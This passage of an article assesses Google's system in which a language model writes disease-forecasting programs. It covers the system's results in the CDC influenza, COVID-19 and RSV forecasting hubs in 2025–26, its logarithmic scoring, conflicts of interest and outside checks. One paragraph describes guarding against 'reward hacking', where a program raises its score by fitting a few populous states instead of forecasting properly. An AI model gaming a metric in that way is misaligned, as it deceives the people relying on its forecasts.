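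The researchers then asked a language model to combine the principles of two models at a time, which produced 26 hybrids, and 11 of these beat both of their parents. They got further ideas from two other Google systems, Deep Research and AI co-scientist. The 14 strategies that beat the ensemble were:

| Source of the idea | Strategies that beat the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Hybrid of two hub models | 10 |
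| Deep Research | 2 |
| AI co-scientist | 1 |
| Rewritten hub model | 1 |

The successful hybrids mostly combined simple components. The two most common were CMU-climate_baseline, which forecasts from what usually happens at that time of year, and UMass-ar6_pooled, which extrapolates from recent weeks. One winning hybrid combined UMass-ar6_pooled with a model that estimates the current reproduction number. The system thus built on methods that human teams had developed and described, many of which the hub had already collected.

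The evidence for the 14 winners is weaker than the evidence for the season-long result. The comparison covered only three forecast dates. It included 624 predictions across four horizons and 52 places, but errors on the same date tend to go in the same direction. The researchers tested at least 37 strategies, nine of which failed to beat even the hub's baseline. If all 37 had been exactly as good as the ensemble, about half would have beaten it by chance. The 14 wins show that the system could produce competitive programs, but a health department would have needed to know in advance which ones to use.

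### Live forecasts for 2025–26

Google entered FluSight when the season's challenge opened in November 2025 and joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs late that year, according to Google Research (2026). It submitted new forecasts live each week, which removed the main problems with the retrospective test.

In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) pooled several machine-written models for each disease. They report that the pooled forecasts "consistently matched or outperformed" CDC's hub ensembles for all three diseases. The system had little past data for RSV.

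The table shows how Google's entries stood in late April 2026. The sizes for influenza and RSV come from CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) and *RSV Ensemble Forecasts*, and each covers a single week. The COVID-19 figure counts the entries in Delphi's charts over about a year, excluding the hub's own baseline and ensemble.

| Disease | Field | Google's standing | Basis |
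|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 37 forecasts from 29 groups | at or near the top | public leaderboard |
| COVID-19 | 18 models | at or near the top | public leaderboard |
| RSV | 14 forecasts from 12 groups | similarly strong | Google's internal analysis |

This is an impressive first season, especially since experience has usually helped in FluSight. The influenza and COVID-19 results are better supported than the RSV result, because RSV had no public leaderboard.

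Google's rankings calculate the WIS on the logarithms of admissions, which gives small states more influence than they would have with raw counts. Suppose a model forecasts 900 admissions in a state that reports 1,000, and 9 in a state that reports 10. The errors are 100 admissions and 1 admission, but both are 0.105 on a logarithmic scale, so a model could rank differently on the two scales. Hines and colleagues also used a logarithmic score to assess FluSight's forecasts of admissions, so Google's choice is not unusual.

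In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that optimising a logarithmic score during the search prevented "reward hacking", in which a program improves its score without doing the task properly. With raw counts, a program could probably improve its score a lot by fitting a few populous states and neglecting the rest. The team also used an automated judge to check that each program implemented the scientific theory it was supposed to follow.

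### A pool against a pool

The winning forecast was itself an ensemble. Google entered Google_SAI-FluEns and Google_SAI-Ensemble in the two older hubs, and their success does not show that a single machine-written program can beat the best human team. Even a small pool has an advantage over a single model, so it would be more informative to compare Google's pool with an equally large pool of human-built models, chosen without knowledge of the outcomes.

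CDC lists Google's influenza entry among the contributors to the FluSight ensemble, so Google's forecast was compared with an ensemble that included it. It was one of 37 forecasts, so including it can't have changed the result much.

Even if the pool of machine-written models only matches the hub's, a system that can write several different models could provide a useful ensemble where few teams take part, as in some European countries. Nobody has shown this with the live US results.

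Google built the system and ran the study that assessed it. Nicholas Reich, who led the original COVID-19 hub, co-authored the prospective paper and is a consultant on the project. He also runs the influenza and COVID-19 leaderboards. Google Research discloses this. The arrangement is less worrying than it would be in a retrospective test, because CDC set the targets and Google had to submit its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Other researchers can also score the same forecasts.

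### Outside checks on the season

As of early December 2026, no independent evaluation of the full 2025–26 season appears to have reported Google's scores separately. CDC evaluates influenza forecasts after each season, according to its *flu forecasting* (2026), but the ten-season review by its staff ends with 2024–25.

Delphi tracks Google's COVID-19 and influenza entries in weekly charts, which show WIS, error relative to the baseline and interval coverage. The charts can restrict the comparison to forecasts that all the models made, which matters because Google's COVID-19 entry joined a year-round hub partway through. Delphi is independent of Google, but it is not a neutral observer because it competes in both hubs with its own model.

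The 2025-26 season was a reasonable test of forecasting skill. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the combined peak of the three diseases fell within the range CDC had predicted in August 2025, but the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected. In February, CDC noted that its influenza forecasts had been less accurate during rapid changes.

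Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, offer an outside check on the benchmark that Google had to beat. They compared FluSight with Polymarket, where people bet on future events, using 16 weekly markets on cumulative influenza hospitalisations between January and May 2026. The market ranked in the bottom quarter of FluSight's entries, and the ensemble beat it on all three scores, even though the comparison favoured the market. Its prices could reflect information that arrived after the FluSight teams had submitted their forecasts.

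Some traders in the first market made the elementary mistake of betting that a cumulative total would fall, and 7.8% of the probability was on totals below the latest reported figure. Dudley and Magdaleno also looked for the best mixture of the two forecasts, because even a weak forecast can add useful information. On two of the scores the best mixture gave the market no weight, and on the third it improved on the ensemble by less than 1%.
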